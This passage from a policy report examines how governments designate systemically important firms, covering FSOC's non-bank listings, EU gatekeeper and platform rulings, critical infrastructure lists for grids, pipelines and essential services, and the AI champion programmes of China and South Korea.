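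AIG's case is less clear. After MetLife's victory, AIG's chief executive spoke of a chance to escape the listing, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016). AIG had about $1 trillion of assets before the crisis, roughly $550 billion when the Council listed it and $500 billion when it left. Most of the shrinkage therefore came before the listing, as did much of the work of closing the derivatives business that had nearly ruined the company. The majority that voted to remove AIG, which included Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed to its further cuts in debt and derivatives. The three members who voted against removal thought AIG had not changed enough since 2013.

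Prudential's assets had grown from about $710 billion to about $830 billion by the time the Council took it off the list. The Council based its decision on new analysis of how policyholders and markets would behave in a crisis, and on state insurance supervision. Its membership had also changed since 2013, and the administration was sceptical of such listings. Jeremy Kress, a law professor who co-wrote *Too Many to Fail*, called the decision unwise and illegal. Alternatively, the Council may have been wrong to list Prudential in the first place, as the dissenters of 2013 had believed.

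### Guidance in 2019, 2023 and 2026

The Council rewrote its guidance in December 2019, when its list was already empty. Under its new "activities-based approach", it would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky product or practice wherever it occurred, and list a firm only if that failed. It also promised to list a firm only if the expected benefits justified the costs, and to assess how likely the firm was to get into distress. One reason for the changes, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), was a form of the boundary problem, in which unlisted competitors would escape the extra costs.

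In November 2023, under President Biden, the Council dropped all three commitments. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring them. The proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would also raise the threshold for a threat from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to a breakdown that could do "severe damage" to the economy. A firm under review would usually have up to 180 days to fix the problem before being designated, so a company in GE Capital's position could shrink and never be designated.

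In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), three advocacy groups oppose the change. They point out that the Council can only recommend rules on activities, and that other regulators can ignore its recommendations. They also object that a firm's compliance costs are much easier to calculate than the benefit of avoiding a crisis. In a hypothetical case, a firm's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion and listing it costs $500 million a year. Listing is then worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of failure by more than 0.05 percentage points, but nobody can measure so small a change.

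The groups add that Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank seemed healthy shortly before they failed. Silicon Valley Bank is a poor example because it had many open supervisory findings, but distress is hard to predict. The Council partly accepts this, saying it would not need to find that distress is reasonably likely and would use the assessment only to judge what a listing could achieve.

The new guidance was not yet final in the autumn. Officials presented the public comments to the Council on 15 July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). On 29 September the Council voted on its budget and minutes but not on the guidance, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and* (2026).

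The wording of the guidance may matter less than the Council's willingness to use it. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the Council has listed no firm for more than a decade, including the years when the 2023 guidance made listing easier. In CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the inspectors general of the financial agencies found that the Council's committee on designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council explained that it had selected no company for review. The inspectors general accepted this explanation because two other committees were watching for threats, and they suggested changing the charter.

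### Three defeats in Luxembourg

European firms have had fewer grounds to dispute designation because EU law relies more on numerical thresholds. The EU's General Court has dismissed three prominent challenges by companies to Commission decisions.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, contested its place on the EU's list of "gatekeepers". The Digital Markets Act of 2022 puts extra competition duties on these companies, which control an important route between businesses and consumers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, it is worth at least €75 billion and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A company can rebut the presumption, as Apple did for its iMessage service.

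ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China, that TikTok's users also used rival services, and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms. The court dismissed the case in July 2024. It held that a company's worldwide value indicates the money it can put into its European service. It also found that TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU, and that its users, especially young ones, spent a lot of time on it. The court found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but none that affected the result. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

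The German fashion retailer Zalando challenged its listing as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, which uses the 45-million-user threshold. Zalando sells its own stock alongside that of other merchants, and it argued that only the merchants' side was a platform. It estimated from the merchants' share of sales that this side had about 31 million users, while the Commission counted all 83 million visitors. In September 2025 the court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen the merchants' offers. Zalando said it would appeal.

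Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million users, so it challenged the threshold. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Case analysis CJEU Amazon T 367 23* (2026), it argued that the article setting the listing criteria was illegal. It said that online shops do not create the kind of systemic risk the law is meant to address, and that the duties violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. In November 2025 the court found that marketplaces can pose such risks, for example by spreading illegal content or undermining consumers' rights. It accepted that the duties could interfere with Amazon's rights but found the interference justified, as the consumer organisation BEUC (2025) reported. Amazon intended to appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

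Officials won the cases in which they had applied a formula, but lost those in which they had to defend a judgement about one firm. The courts applied different laws, however, and the Council lost mainly because it broke its own rules. The European rulings also settle little about whether the firms were dangerous, because the formula doesn't require proof of harm.

### Safer, or out of sight

When a firm leaves a list, it may have become less dangerous, or the supervisor may have stopped monitoring a danger that remains. GE Capital best fits the first explanation, but much of its business only changed owners. Some loans went to Wells Fargo, a bank on the global list with a large deposit base, where they are probably safer than at a company that depended on commercial paper. Antares remained a private lender outside bank supervision. In the break-even formula, most of the activity moved (m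 was large), but the risk per unit probably fell for part of it (k was below 1).

GE Capital's later history supports both readings. In January 2018, about 18 months after GE Capital left the list, General Electric disclosed that old long-term care insurance policies would cost far more than it had reserved. It took a $6.2 billion charge and agreed to add about $15 billion to its insurers' reserves over seven years. The losses hurt shareholders without causing a panic, which is consistent with the Council's view that GE Capital no longer threatened the financial system. But the losses came from a business that GE Capital had owned the whole time it was listed, so federal supervision had not exposed the problem.

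Prudential fits the pessimistic reading better, because it left the list without shrinking. Yet the Federal Reserve never completed special capital rules for the listed insurers, so Prudential mainly lost a federal supervisor for the whole group, while state regulators continued to supervise its insurance companies. None of the three insurers has failed since leaving, but, as with the listed banks, failures are too rare for this to show much.

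The firms that resist are also a skewed sample. A company that gains from being listed has no reason to sue or to sell half its assets, so judging by court cases overstates the average burden. Most platforms on the EU's list have not contested their designation, perhaps because the duties cost them little, they value the status or they expect to lose. Resistance also reflects only the cost to the firm. As Hellwig argued about bank capital, shareholders may fight a requirement that benefits society as a whole.

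The firms that never joined the list are better evidence on whether the American supervisor stopped watching non-banks. If all four firms had left the list because they had become safer, a Council still using its power should have listed, or at least formally reviewed, some of the non-banks that grew in the meantime. Non-bank lenders now make about two-thirds of American mortgages, according to Public Citizen, but the designations committee did not examine any of them in the period the inspectors general studied. The Council may have been right that none of these lenders met the legal test, but it published no assessment of an individual firm that would let outsiders check.

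## Audits and inspections of critical infrastructure operators

Public records are better for power grids and pipelines than for the Oversight Council's work on non-banks, because supervisors inspect the operators and government auditors inspect the supervisors. For this infrastructure, a state needs a list of operators and a list of the equipment at each one that needs protection. Operators often drew up the equipment lists themselves, and auditors found many of the faults in them.

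### American electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the standards take effect once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC approved the first eight on cybersecurity in January 2008. Under the first of these, each company had to work through three steps:

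1. Devise its own method of assessing risk.
2. Use that method to list its "critical assets", meaning the power plants, substations, control centres and other facilities whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid.
3. List the computers and networks essential to running them, its "critical cyber assets".

Most of the duties in the other seven standards, such as access controls and recovery plans, applied only to equipment that reached the third step, so a company with an empty list had little else to do.

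NERC then asked companies which assets they had listed as critical in the second half of 2008. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), by NERC's chief security officer, reported that only 31 percent of respondents had named at least one critical asset, and 23 percent a critical cyber asset. A low overall figure was not surprising, since most companies on NERC's register are small. But only 29 percent of companies that own or operate power plants had named a critical asset, as had fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners.

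Assante's explanation was that engineers were assessing substations one at a time. Planners design the grid to survive the loss of its most important single component, so an engineer who considers the failure of one substation will usually find that the grid copes. But an attacker can take over many substations at once, and can misuse equipment as well as switch it off. Assante also suspected that companies had started with an empty list of critical assets and added to it. He asked them to start with every asset on the list and justify each removal.

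Cost probably mattered too. A company pays to protect whatever it lists, while much of the damage from a widespread blackout falls on other companies and their customers. FERC (2009) called the results a significant concern and noted that it had already told NERC to arrange outside review of the lists. NERC collected the answers before its audits began in July 2009, so they are good evidence that companies wrote short lists but don't show how well the companies protected their equipment.

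NERC reviewed the companies' methods, concluded that they generally missed critical assets, and replaced them with 17 fixed criteria. According to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011), a power plant would count as critical if its units could together produce 1,500 megawatts. Transmission equipment would count if it ran at 500 kilovolts, or at 300 kilovolts or more in a substation with enough connections to others. NERC surveyed companies on what the new criteria would change.

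| Equipment classed as critical | Companies' own methods | Fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Substations of 500 kilovolts and above | 270 | 437 |
| Substations of 300 kilovolts and above | 50% | 70% |
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |

Under the criteria, fewer small power plants would count as critical than before. Every plant that grid operators rely on to restart the system after a total blackout was supposed to count, but companies classed only 93 percent of them as critical. NERC attributed part of the gap to confusion over the term. Of the 507 restart plants that did count, 273 had no critical cyber assets, so they would be on the list of critical assets without taking on most of the security duties.

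FERC also found that NERC had proposed its most severe penalty rating for a company that drew up no list of critical assets, but no rating for one that left a critical asset off its list. FERC told NERC to fix this, because equipment missing from the list would be left out of every later check.

Two companies opposed the change. Hydro-Québec objected that voltage and megawatts do not measure how much a facility matters to reliability, and wanted to keep companies' own assessments alongside the criteria. NV Energy thought the new rule would cover facilities whose protection added little. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) rejected both objections, mainly because the new rule would protect more of the equipment that clearly needed it, such as control centres. Hydro-Québec's complaint applies to almost any threshold, but NERC had already relied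 on companies' own assessments and found that they used their discretion to list too little.

FERC had a different worry about fixed criteria. If the law protects only equipment above a published threshold, an attacker can use the threshold to work out which equipment has no mandatory protection. Before the 2012 version of the standards took effect, the next version replaced it. The new version partly addressed this concern by sorting computer systems into high, medium and low impact and giving operators some duties even for low-impact systems.

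Those categories are still in use, and NERC is still adjusting their boundaries. In March 2026 FERC approved a formula that gives a control centre points for each transmission line it controls, with more points for higher voltages. A total of 6,000 points generally separates medium from low impact, with an exception for local systems that mainly serve their own customers. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) cites a field test of 22 organisations on both sides of that threshold. None of them could have harmed the grid enough to merit the medium category, which suggests that the threshold is cautious.

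Audits and companies' own reports have revealed many lapses. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against one utility, which the press identified as Duke Energy, for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. The case shows that a designated company can fall well short of its duties and that its violations can be detected, but the number of violations does not indicate whether attackers exploited any of them.

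### The EU's essential services

The EU's first law on the cybersecurity of infrastructure, the Network and Information Security (NIS) Directive of 2016, required each member state to name its "operators of essential services" in seven sectors, including energy, health and drinking water. A company qualified if it provided an essential service that depended on computer networks and could be seriously disrupted by an incident. Named companies had to manage their security risks and report serious incidents.

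The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)546* (2019) reported that countries had named between 20 and 10,897 operators each, with an average of 633. A single country named more than half of the total, and without it the average would fall to about 250 or less. Larger countries named more operators, but population does not explain the differences. The number of energy operators ranged from 0.3 to 29 per million inhabitants, and the number of banks from 0.07 to 51 per million among the countries that named any.

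Governments interpreted the same criteria differently. Estonia had one broad heading for electricity supply, for example, while Bulgaria listed distribution, transmission, production and the electricity market separately. Thresholds also varied. A company that managed the internet addresses of 120,000 domains would have exceeded the threshold in Poland, Denmark and Austria, but not in Germany or the United Kingdom, where it was 250,000. Some countries used no thresholds, and others combined several factors in a scoring formula.

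Most governments picked the operators themselves, although they often relied on questionnaires that the companies filled in. A few asked companies to identify themselves. The Commission thought this could work as well if the criteria were clear and the fines for failing to do so were high enough. Some officials preferred to give the job to one central authority, because companies were reluctant to give their usual regulator information it might use against them in other matters.

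The Commission's evidence was incomplete. Only 15 countries had sent substantial data by the November 2018 deadline, and the data from five still had gaps when the review came out. Countries did not have to name their operators, so the Commission could not check whether they treated similar companies the same way. Some governments classified the names, which also made it harder for countries to consult each other about companies that worked across borders, and only two did so comprehensively. The review shows that the lists were inconsistent, which matters for fair competition, but a country that named thousands of operators was not necessarily safer than one that named 20.

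In 2022 the EU's NIS2 directive replaced most of this discretion with a rule based on size. It covers organisations in 18 sectors that have at least 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. It also covers some organisations of any size, including registries of internet domains and a country's sole provider of an essential service. Most larger organisations in the most sensitive sectors are classed as "essential" and can expect routine inspections. Most others are classed as "important", and supervisors examine them only after signs of non-compliance. Essential organisations face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

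Size is easier to apply consistently, but it is a weaker sign of danger. According to the 2019 review, a small clinic can lose patients' lives if its systems fail, and a small logistics company can be an essential link in a supply chain. Governments can still add such organisations. The greater change is in the number of organisations covered, which European politicians expected to be about 160,000 under NIS2, or roughly 6,000 per member state. At that scale the law resembles a general rule for medium-sized and large companies, and no supervisor can inspect them all closely. Governments had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 that had not fully done so.

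The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveys organisations covered by these laws about their spending. Its 2022 survey covered 1,080 of them in all 27 member states. The median organisation spent 6.7 percent of its IT budget on information security, down from 7.7 percent a year earlier. The share rose to 7.1 percent in the 2023 survey and 9 percent in 2024. In the 2021 survey, about half of the organisations said the first directive had had a significant effect on their security.

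The surveys are weak evidence that listing raised spending, because they have no comparison group of unlisted organisations and ransomware was pushing up security budgets everywhere. The sample also changed when NIS2 brought in new sectors. ENISA's incident figures cover costs, with the median direct cost of a major incident doubling from €100,000 in the 2021 survey to €200,000 in 2022. They are little evidence of whether listed organisations had fewer incidents, and the rise in cost could reflect better accounting as well as worse attacks.

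### American pipelines after Colonial

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for the security of American pipelines. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines, under which operators identified their own critical facilities. It also ranked pipeline systems by risk and visited some operators to review their security.

*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that, much as in electricity, operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities. GAO thought vague definitions in TSA's guidelines might be partly responsible. TSA's own oversight was also weak. Its pipeline branch had 14 staff in 2013 and one in 2014. TSA's risk ranking used pipeline volumes from 2010 and gave every system the same threat score, because officials lacked the information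 to tell them apart. TSA had not recorded for five years whether operators acted on its recommendations.

By December 2020 TSA had clarified the definitions. On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, discovered that criminals had attacked its business network with ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays. Gordon (2021) told the Senate in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the company disconnected the pipeline's control systems to keep the attackers out, which stopped the flow of fuel. Petrol ran short across the southeastern states. As of 11 May, investigators had found no sign that the attackers had touched the control systems.

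The Colonial Pipeline attack is hard to blame on a gap in the list of designated firms. Any list based on the volume of fuel carried would have included Colonial, but a high place in TSA's ranking brought no binding cybersecurity duties. A better inventory of critical facilities might not have helped either, because the attackers came in through the office network.

TSA responded within weeks, using its power to issue urgent directives without public consultation. The first directive, in May 2021, required listed operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents within 12 hours (later 24) and assess their own weaknesses. The second, in July, required protection against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of their network design. Both were temporary, but TSA has renewed them repeatedly. Later versions of the second gave operators more freedom in how they met its goals.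 The 2023 version focused on testing and reporting, and DWT's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023) predicted that it would require only modest changes.

The directives apply only to operators that TSA has designated and notified (TSA, *SD Pipeline-2021-02E*, 2024). TSA (2026) says it selected the top 100 of more than 2,200 operators, mainly by the volume of energy they carry. These 100 move 85 percent of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids. TSA can therefore cover most of the product by supervising less than 5 percent of the operators, which is a strong argument for a short list. Ranking by volume can still miss a small pipeline that is the only supply of a power station or military base, and TSA added data on both to its risk ranking in 2023.

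Some self-identification remains, because a listed operator can still conclude that it has no critical computer systems. It must report that conclusion to TSA, which can then question it.

TSA's administrator, David Pekoske, said that every operator had responded to the first directive, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but responding only meant submitting a self-assessment on time. A later audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, judged that the directives should strengthen operators' defences if they carried them out, but found that TSA had not made sure that all of them did so in time (DHS OIG, 2023). Several had missed one or more requirements of the second directive, HSToday reported. TSA had sent warnings and agreed action plans with operators, but it could not easily identify which requirements remained unmet because it had no formal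 system for tracking them.

TSA had approved every listed operator's plan by January 2026. Many first drafts needed several revisions, which TSA attributed to confusion about what it wanted. Operators told TSA that keeping the paperwork up to date takes about 800 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. The estimate leaves out the cost of the security measures, but it suggests that the paperwork is a light burden for companies of this size and gives them little reason to shrink to avoid it.

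GAO's later work concerns TSA's performance more than the operators'. Sherman (2024), in *Surface Transportation*, told Congress that TSA's directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, the kind of attack that had prompted them. TSA also had no measures of whether its efforts on internet-connected and industrial equipment were working. By November 2024, TSA and its parent department had fully carried out only one of the six recommendations GAO had made on transport cybersecurity since 2018. That month TSA proposed a permanent rule, which it had earlier aimed to finish by September.

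### Compliance and incidents

The inspections described so far mostly compare a company's conduct with a written requirement. They are good at finding gaps, such as an empty list or an overdue test, and these gaps often led to better rules. They provide much less evidence about whether listed operators suffer fewer attacks. TSA's performance measures, which GAO accepted in 2020 as clear and measurable, have the same limit. One measure's target was for 80 percent of cybersecurity assessments to show compliance with TSA's guidelines, which TSA could meet or miss regardless of how many attacks succeeded that year.

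Incident counts can mislead regulators about whether listing works, because listing also changes how much companies report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 operators suffer 40 incidents a year and report a quarter of them, or ten. Listing improves their defences and forces them to report more, so they now suffer 30 incidents and report 80 percent of them, or 24. Recorded incidents have more than doubled although actual incidents have fallen by a quarter, and a regulator who looked only at the record would conclude that the list had failed.

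Severe attacks are easier to notice because effects such as fuel shortages are hard to hide, but there are very few of them. In the best-known attack on a power grid, hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian utilities in 2015 and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Like bank failures, such events are too rare to allow a useful comparison between listed operators and others over a few years.

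A size rule offers a better chance of measuring an effect. NIS2 covers organisations with 55 staff but leaves out many otherwise similar ones with 45. Researchers could compare how often attacks succeed among the thousands of organisations just above and below the threshold, using insurance claims or criminals' own lists of victims instead of mandatory reports. Companies that limit their head count to avoid the rules would distort the comparison, as banks that cluster below asset thresholds do, but the sample would still be much larger than the global bank list provides.

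Risk migration also works differently here. A refinery usually cannot send its fuel through another company's pipeline, and households cannot choose which transmission line supplies them. Little activity therefore moves when duties get stricter, so m in the break-even formula is close to zero. But if listed operators become harder targets, criminals who only want a ransom can turn to the 2,100 unlisted ones. FERC's warning about published criteria concerns the same danger, though FERC described it as a possibility, not a known case.

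Whether a list is public also affects how much designation entrenches the firms on it. The global bank list is public, so investors can reward a bank for being on it. If a government keeps the names of its essential operators confidential, as some EU members did, lenders and customers can't react to the designation. Many operators are also already regional monopolies, so they have little market position to gain. Neither point applies to the technology companies that sell to infrastructure operators, which are now appearing on lists as well.

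### Suppliers of technology to finance

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must give their supervisors a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to judge how much disruption each supplier's failure would cause and how easily clients could replace it. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 "critical" suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, although several of the listed cloud companies sell access to AI models.

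Because the selection relies on clients' records, a supplier cannot stay off the list by understating its own importance, which was the weakness in the American lists of critical assets. One of the authorities leads the oversight of each listed supplier. It can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and fine a supplier that does not cooperate. The act also lets an unlisted supplier apply to be named as critical. That option makes sense only if some companies expect to gain from it, for example by using the status to reassure banks choosing a cloud provider.

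A second EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals with physical threats such as sabotage and floods. It gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify critical entities in 11 sectors, including energy, transport, water and food. Officials choose them case by case, considering how many people rely on a service, whether alternatives exist and how far an interruption would spread. The directive therefore restores some of the national discretion that NIS2 reduced. Each government must notify the organisations it picks within a month. From notification, they have nine months to assess their risks and ten to take protective measures, so any audits will come later.

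The United Kingdom has the legal power to make a similar list for finance. A 2023 act lets the Treasury name "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the regulators' rules for them took effect on 1 January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not named any. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but that label covers a whole sector and imposes no security duties on any company by itself. A bill introduced in November 2025 would let regulators name individual suppliers on which essential services depend.

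## Case studies of national AI champions

Firms want to be designated national champions, so a state could make safety a condition of selection. China and South Korea have both chosen AI champions under published criteria, so readers can check what each government required.

### China's national AI team

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. That November the Ministry of Science and Technology picked four private companies to build "open innovation platforms", which offer data, software and computing services to other firms. It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The ministry added SenseTime in 2018 for computer vision, and ten more companies in August 2019, for a total of 15.

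China's Ministry of Science and Technology explains in its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019) how it chooses companies to run these platforms. A company applies, or provincial officials recommend it, for one narrow field of AI, and in principle each field gets one platform. A panel of experts hears the applicant and judges its technology, its plan and the services it would offer to others. People who run existing platforms can sit on the panel, so earlier champions can help choose later ones. The ministry makes the final decision.

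A chosen company has four tasks:

1. Do research in its field together with other companies and universities.
2. Turn the results into products.
3. Share test data, models and software with other developers.
4. Help small companies and start-ups to build on the platform.

A designated company writes an annual report, which provincial officials check before it goes to the ministry. The company pays most of the costs. The state mainly provides access, according to *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Baidu got places to test its cars, Tencent got public medical data, iFlytek got work with the courts, and SenseTime got access to surveillance systems.

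A company could complete all four tasks and file every annual report without testing its systems for safety. The guidance does have two clauses that a safety regulator could use. Companies should follow the government's 2019 principles for responsible AI, and the ministry will shut down a platform that has "a negative effect on society". But the guidance does not define such an effect or make anyone responsible for measuring it.

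### Champions as a channel for rules

A state with few inspectors might still use its champions to pass rules on to other companies. According to DigiChina, the 15 companies could do this because they design the interfaces and data formats that smaller developers depend on, and they write standards with officials and universities. Alibaba's City Brain, for example, manages traffic and utilities for several local governments. DigiChina infers that Alibaba must therefore make sure its partners obey the laws on critical infrastructure, though it cites no contract or statute for this. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, add that SenseTime represents computer-vision companies in drafting national AI standards.

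This makes a narrow version of the claim plausible. A platform owner can refuse service to partners who break a rule, but in 2019 China had few AI safety rules to enforce.

The companies also influence the state, and their access to political bodies makes regulatory capture easier. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used his seat on China's top political advisory body in 2022 to propose policies that would speed up commercial self-driving, the field the ministry had given his company. Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature.

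The clearest example of firms acting as a channel came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body guided by the industry ministry, rather than from the champion list. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups drew up recommendations and a joint pledge. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that these became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Officials led the working groups, so the link is fairly direct, though they might have written similar rules anyway. The companies had their influence as members of the alliance, which they could join without the science ministry assigning them a field of AI.

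### Filing rules and voluntary commitments

China's main safety instrument is a filing system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, companies have had to file generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview (解, 任 and 周, 2026), two earlier rules, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media, have the same trigger. Because the duty depends on the kind of service, it applies equally to start-ups and national champions.

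By the end of 2025 companies had filed 748 generative AI services, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator announced 48 more for January and February 2026 and 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868. A system that covers this many services is closer to licensing than to designation. It also tests mostly for forbidden content. Under the technical standard published in 2024, a provider samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover political content, discrimination and privacy, among other things, and a model could pass while still being good at writing malware.

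Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that Beijing would need to add very little to its compliance rules to control a model with dangerous hacking abilities. This is probably right about Beijing's legal power, but whether the regulator would notice the danger depends on what it tests for.

The instrument closest to testing for severe risks is voluntary. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to set up safety teams, to have experts attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect their data and infrastructure, and to publish information about their models' limits. Singer compares these commitments with those that mostly Western companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul text centres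 on red lines, which are dangerous abilities that a company defines in advance, along with its planned response if a model reaches them. The Chinese text puts less emphasis on red lines and more on data security and open-source models.

Comparing the signatories with Cheng and Lim's list of champions shows how little the two overlap.

| Champion | Chosen | Field | State-owned equity, December 2024 | Among the first 17 signatories |
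|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 2017 | Smart cities | 0 | Yes |
| Baidu | 2017 | Self-driving vehicles | 0 | Yes |
| Tencent | 2017 | Medical imaging | 0 | Yes |
| iFlytek | 2017 | Speech | 13.3% | Yes |
| SenseTime | 2018 | Computer vision | 0 | Yes |
| Huawei | 2019 | Basic software and hardware | 0 | Yes |
| Megvii | 2019 | Visual perception | 0 | Yes |
| Qihoo 360 | 2019 | Security | 0.6% | Yes |
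| Hikvision | 2019 | Video | 41.6% | No |
| Yitu | 2019 | Visual computing | 23.7% | No |
| Ping An | 2019 | Financial inclusion | 13.4% | No |
| JD.com | 2019 | Supply chains | 0 | No |
| Mininglamp | 2019 | Marketing | 0 | No |
| TAL Education | 2019 | Education | 0 | No |
| Xiaomi | 2019 | Home automation | 0 | No |

The 17 signatories were eight of the 15 champions and nine other companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Companies seem to have signed because they build large models, whether or not the science ministry had named them champions. State ownership does not explain who signed either, since only two of the five champions with state shareholders did.

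Compliance is hard to judge. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) states that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was absent when the Chinese commitments were reissued in July 2025. A reader replied under the article that the July text was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. Even if the reader is right, those disclosures were self-reported.

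The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, mainly represents the country abroad. As of mid-2025 it neither tested models nor set binding rules for developers, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

### What China added in 2025 and 2026

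Most of the additions either apply to everyone or are not binding. The second version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, is not binding, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks it may preview future standards. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, is binding, but it too applies based on the type of service.

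The Chinese state appears to be starting to treat the strongest developers differently. In late June 2026 a State Council meeting called for a tiered approach and better rules on testing and certification. Trivium China interprets this as preparation for controlling model releases (*State Council signals AI safety testing regime*, 2026). In July the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026), citing Reuters. Of the three companies, only Alibaba had been named a champion by the science ministry. The Commerce Ministry apparently chose them for their models' capabilities, as a safety regulator would, though its concern was foreign access.

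Another approach is to work through the firms that host other people's software. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that after security warnings about OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, the industry alliance concentrated on cloud providers. It collected their best practices and ran security tests. The EU takes a similar approach with its legal list of critical technology suppliers to finance, but the Chinese effort has no such list.

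Several of the voluntary safety steps reported in autumn 2026 came from companies that the science ministry had never designated as national champions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered ByteDance's new safety department, the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and limits on the hacking capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi.

### South Korea's sovereign AI models

On 4 August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to develop AI models that would not depend on foreign ones. Teams from Kakao, KT, Motif Technologies, Konan Technology and the university KAIST lost, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The winners were to receive help with computing chips, data and salaries, and the government planned to give them the label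 "K-AI". *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (Nam, 2025) reports that the government also promised to promote their models in public services.

Unlike the Chinese programme, the Korean one is a knockout competition. The ministry planned to drop one team every six months. In January 2026 it dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and opened a place for a new team, which went to Motif. In August it dropped Motif, whose model had matched those of large foreign companies on hard tests of coding and agents. Ryu Je-myung, the deputy minister, attributed the decision mainly to a lower score for usability, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Two teams are to remain after the third evaluation.

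*South Korea advances three teams to final stage of sovereign AI-model project* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the second evaluation used global benchmarks, real-world applications and assessments of how usable the models were for the public. None of these is a safety test, but the competition shows that a state can enforce a condition on its champions. In January the ministry ruled that Naver Cloud's model was not independent enough because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver Cloud, one of the country's largest technology companies, lost its place within six months of winning it. The ministry could have enforced a safety requirement in the same way, but it did not set one.

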